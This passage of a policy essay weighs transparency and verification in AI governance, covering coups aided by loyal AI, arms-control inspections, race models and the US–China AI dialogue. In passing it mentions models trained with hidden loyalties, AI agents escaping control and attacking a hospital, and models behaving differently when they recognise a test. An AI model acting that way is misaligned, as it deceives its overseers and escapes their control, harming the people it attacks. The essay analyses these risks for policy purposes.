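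The report worries about AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, about hidden loyalties that somebody trains into a model before an army or ministry adopts it, and about a few people having sole access to the most capable systems. Suppose a plot needs 100 people and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

If AI systems replace all but five of them, the chance falls to 23%. Transparency could restore some of the lost protection by letting outsiders learn what the internal models can do and who uses them and for what, examine the models for hidden loyalties, and get access to the same systems.

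The argument for transparency works best against coups, because a coup depends on surprise and the people who would lose power have every reason to respond before it succeeds. But choosing whom to tell is difficult. If a president is planning the coup, reporting to an agency the president controls does not help, so more than one body has to see the records. Methods for finding hidden loyalties in AI systems are also immature, and an audit that finds none might give false reassurance.

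### Transparency that helps an attacker

Coe and Vaynman mainly argue that arms control is rare because inspections reveal too much. Monitoring has to be good enough to detect cheating without giving the other side so much military information that attacking or arming becomes more attractive than keeping the agreement. In the earlier example, the rival had to notice 24% of failed attempts. If any inspection that detected more than 15% would also show the rival how to win a war, no level of monitoring would satisfy both governments.

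They find this trade-off between transparency and security in Iraq during the 1990s. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors had good reason to search them, but he also lived there while the United States was trying to overthrow him. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also ran his personal security. His fear that inspections would endanger him was reasonable, especially after reports that American intelligence had used UNSCOM, the UN inspection body, as cover.

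Coe and Vaynman go too far in concluding that without this trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. Even full inspections might not have satisfied an American government that wanted Saddam gone, and Iraq had spent four years lying to UNSCOM about real weapons.

The account of the years between the world wars is more convincing. The great powers agreed limits on large warships, which took years to build and which spies could count in the dockyards. They failed to limit aircraft, partly because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military models. Inspectors could have checked, but Britain feared they would discover the "bareness of the cupboard", as one minister described its shortage of military supplies.

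In the 1980s, Americans negotiating the ban on intermediate-range missiles proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they did not want Soviet inspectors in American factories. The final treaty relied on narrower checks. At one Soviet factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones.

AI data centres may be easier to open to inspectors than missile factories, because private companies own most of them and many hold no military secrets. But the centres hold valuable model weights, and their locations could help an enemy choose targets. Zero-knowledge proofs and trusted clusters would serve much the same purpose as the factory sensor. Coe and Vaynman also suggest an outside monitor that reports only whether each side is complying, though both sides would have to trust it to expose cheating and keep spies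 out.

### Racing to the precipice

Information about a rival can increase the danger even if nobody plans an attack. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

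A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2 each know only their own capability c, each does best to set its level of precautions s to c/2, so a leader with a capability of 1.5 takes a 25% risk of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the leader sets s equal to its lead. The other team could then catch up only by taking no precautions, which would guarantee a disaster. If the rival's capability is 1.2, the leader is ahead by 0.3 and takes a 70% risk. If the rival's capability is 0.2, the leader can take full precautions.

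Public information therefore makes an uneven race safer and a close one more dangerous. Averaging over all the possible capabilities gives these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Capability range (μ) | Teams know neither capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

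All three cases are safest when neither team knows either team's capability, but a real developer usually knows something about its own. In the last row, where the teams are less hostile than in the first and skimping on safety matters more relative to capability, making both capabilities public is safer than letting each team know only its own.

The model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck by giving the team with the higher score a winning probability of

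1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead))

In this formula, e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity, and m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.3 gives a 57% chance of winning if m = 1 and an 86% chance if m = 6. In the plotted settings, which include high enmity, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6.

Nobody knows the value of m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low while researchers are still searching for an approach that works, and high when a new technology refines an existing one. AI developers that mainly enlarge and refine known kinds of model may be closer to the high end, which is more dangerous.

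The same paper offers South Africa as a case in which secrecy prevented a race. The country had built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without provoking its rivals to build their own. But a hidden weapons programme is what nuclear inspectors try to find, and the example shows how much the race models leave out. They include the risk of accidents but not the risk that the winner will misuse what it has built.

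They also don't allow the teams to make an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. Two companies that learn they are level might race harder, but they might also agree to a verified limit that neither would accept without knowing the other's position.

Experiments haven't settled whether transparency reduces misuse. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified race often chose unsafe development in response to their rivals, even when it put them at substantial risk. They did so less often when the risk could reach 90%. The paper recommends more transparency, monitoring and credible commitments to safety. But if falling behind makes people reckless, telling them they are behind could lead to more unsafe development unless it is combined with such commitments.

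### Dangerous recipes and powerful monitors

Some information is dangerous whatever the state of the race, and nobody can withdraw it once it has been shared. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that concern about biological terrorism grew after scientists put the gene sequences of Ebola, influenza and other deadly pathogens on the internet. Suppose one person in 10,000 would misuse a set of instructions. The chance that at least one such person sees them is 0.2% if they are shown to 20 reviewers and 63% if they are shown to 10,000 readers.

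With more readers, there are also more people who might find a mistake, which is why Drexler favoured open debate about safety designs for nanotechnology. Whether openness reduces misuse depends largely on how quickly defenders can use what they learn. A company can fix a software flaw within days, but a country may need years to prepare for a new pathogen.

Collecting information also gives power to whoever collects it. An agency that could see every large computation in the world would know which companies were ahead and what foreign armies were working on. A government that scanned people's conversations with AI systems for signs of terrorism could use the same scans to find its critics. Monitors can limit this danger by collecting less. Checking a limit on training requires chip counts and power records, but not what customers typed. Someone outside the agency should also be able to see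 what its staff have searched for.

### Publishing the evidence or only the verdict

In September 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers do not yet have a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies' public statements about this are too vague to prove or disprove. Auditors therefore have no agreed standard to certify against. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible.

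She expects publication to help companies learn from each other. Sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult, so their staff mostly learn about each other's safety methods from public reports, which are seldom detailed enough for them to copy the methods. Publication would also bring in scientists who stand to gain less from fast development than company employees do. It would let readers judge the evaluators too, since leniency is easier to detect in a full account of an evaluator's methods than in a bare verdict.

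Cotra accepts that evaluators cannot publish everything. METR described its methods in its Hugging Face report but withheld the prompts it gave AI models. Anthropic's redactions later that autumn showed that a company might remove much more.

An advantage of confidential review is that a company may show an evaluator things it would never publish, such as methods that would help a rival move faster or test results that would help someone make a weapon. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events in its role-playing games about an AI race. It suggests that compulsory transparency could help even if only government officials saw the information.

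The choice between confidential inspection and public disclosure depends mostly on what is being checked. If a treaty forbids training runs above 10^26 FLOP, a trusted inspector can report whether a run exceeded the limit, and outsiders lose little by not seeing the records. Experts can't yet give a similar yes or no on whether a model is safe, so a confidential verdict hides judgements that other experts might dispute, like those behind METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration. Cotra is therefore right about most of today's safety questions, but her argument will weaken as researchers agree on standards.

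The case for publication is strongest for safety methods. It is weaker for details that speed up AI development, because publishing them could accelerate a close race. The same experiment sometimes reveals both kinds of information.

### The US–China dialogue

Governments have started by agreeing to talk, a more modest step than publication or inspection. Before President Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. After the visit, the White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China calls the China–US AI Dialogue, would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Both governments also announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

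War on the Rocks (2026), a national security publication, describes these arrangements as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and avoid a war neither wants. These measures include no verification or enforcement. The best-known precedent is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. The United States used it to prevent misunderstandings during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973.

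Transparency measures can work without inspectors when both sides benefit from the truth. If an American company's AI agents escaped and attacked a Chinese hospital, the US government would want to tell China quickly that it had not ordered the attack. But an attacker could use the same kind of message to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident, and China would need records to tell the difference. The message might also come late, since a developer may need days to trace an attack to its own agents, as OpenAI did in July.

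Experts at a Brookings Institution event in October expected only limited cooperation at first, according to *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), a report in the Chinese state-owned newspaper China Daily. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed technical exchanges on topics such as models that behave differently when they recognise a test. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was not yet a suitable framework because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the necessary data.

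On 10 November Bessent said he expected the governments to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports Bessent as saying they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a vaguer account, in which Xi called for the two countries to keep AI "under human control".

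Neither government has explained how the military understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*. Checking compliance would require inspecting weapons software, which is the problem Altmann raises. The Straits Times expected the two presidents to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. There, they could make the incident channel more useful by defining a serious incident and setting a deadline for reporting one.

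The dialogue so far may reduce misunderstandings, but it does little to deter cheating because it barely changes the probability that either government would catch the other (p) or the sanction that would follow (S).

### Who should receive which information

Transparency is most likely to reduce misuse that depends on secrecy, takes months to prepare and threatens people who can still stop it. Even then, different people should receive different information.

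| Information | Who should receive it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests, failed safeguards and incidents | The public, apart from details that would help an attacker | Researchers have no settled standards and need to check each other's judgement |
| Whether a developer has kept a definite limit | Inspectors see the evidence; rivals and the public see the verdict | The verdict can reassure rivals without exposing weights or military secrets |
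| Who uses the most capable internal models, and for what | Independent evaluators and more than one public body | A plotter might control any single recipient |
| Weapons instructions and closely guarded model weights | A few vetted reviewers | Nobody can withdraw them once they spread |

It is harder to decide how much developers should disclose about their exact progress towards a more capable model. The public needs to know roughly how fast AI is improving to decide whether to slow it down, but a daily comparison of two close rivals could push both to cut corners. Developers could publish broad measures of progress every few months and give regulators the details immediately. If the measures showed a close race, that would be the time to offer both developers a limit that inspectors could check.
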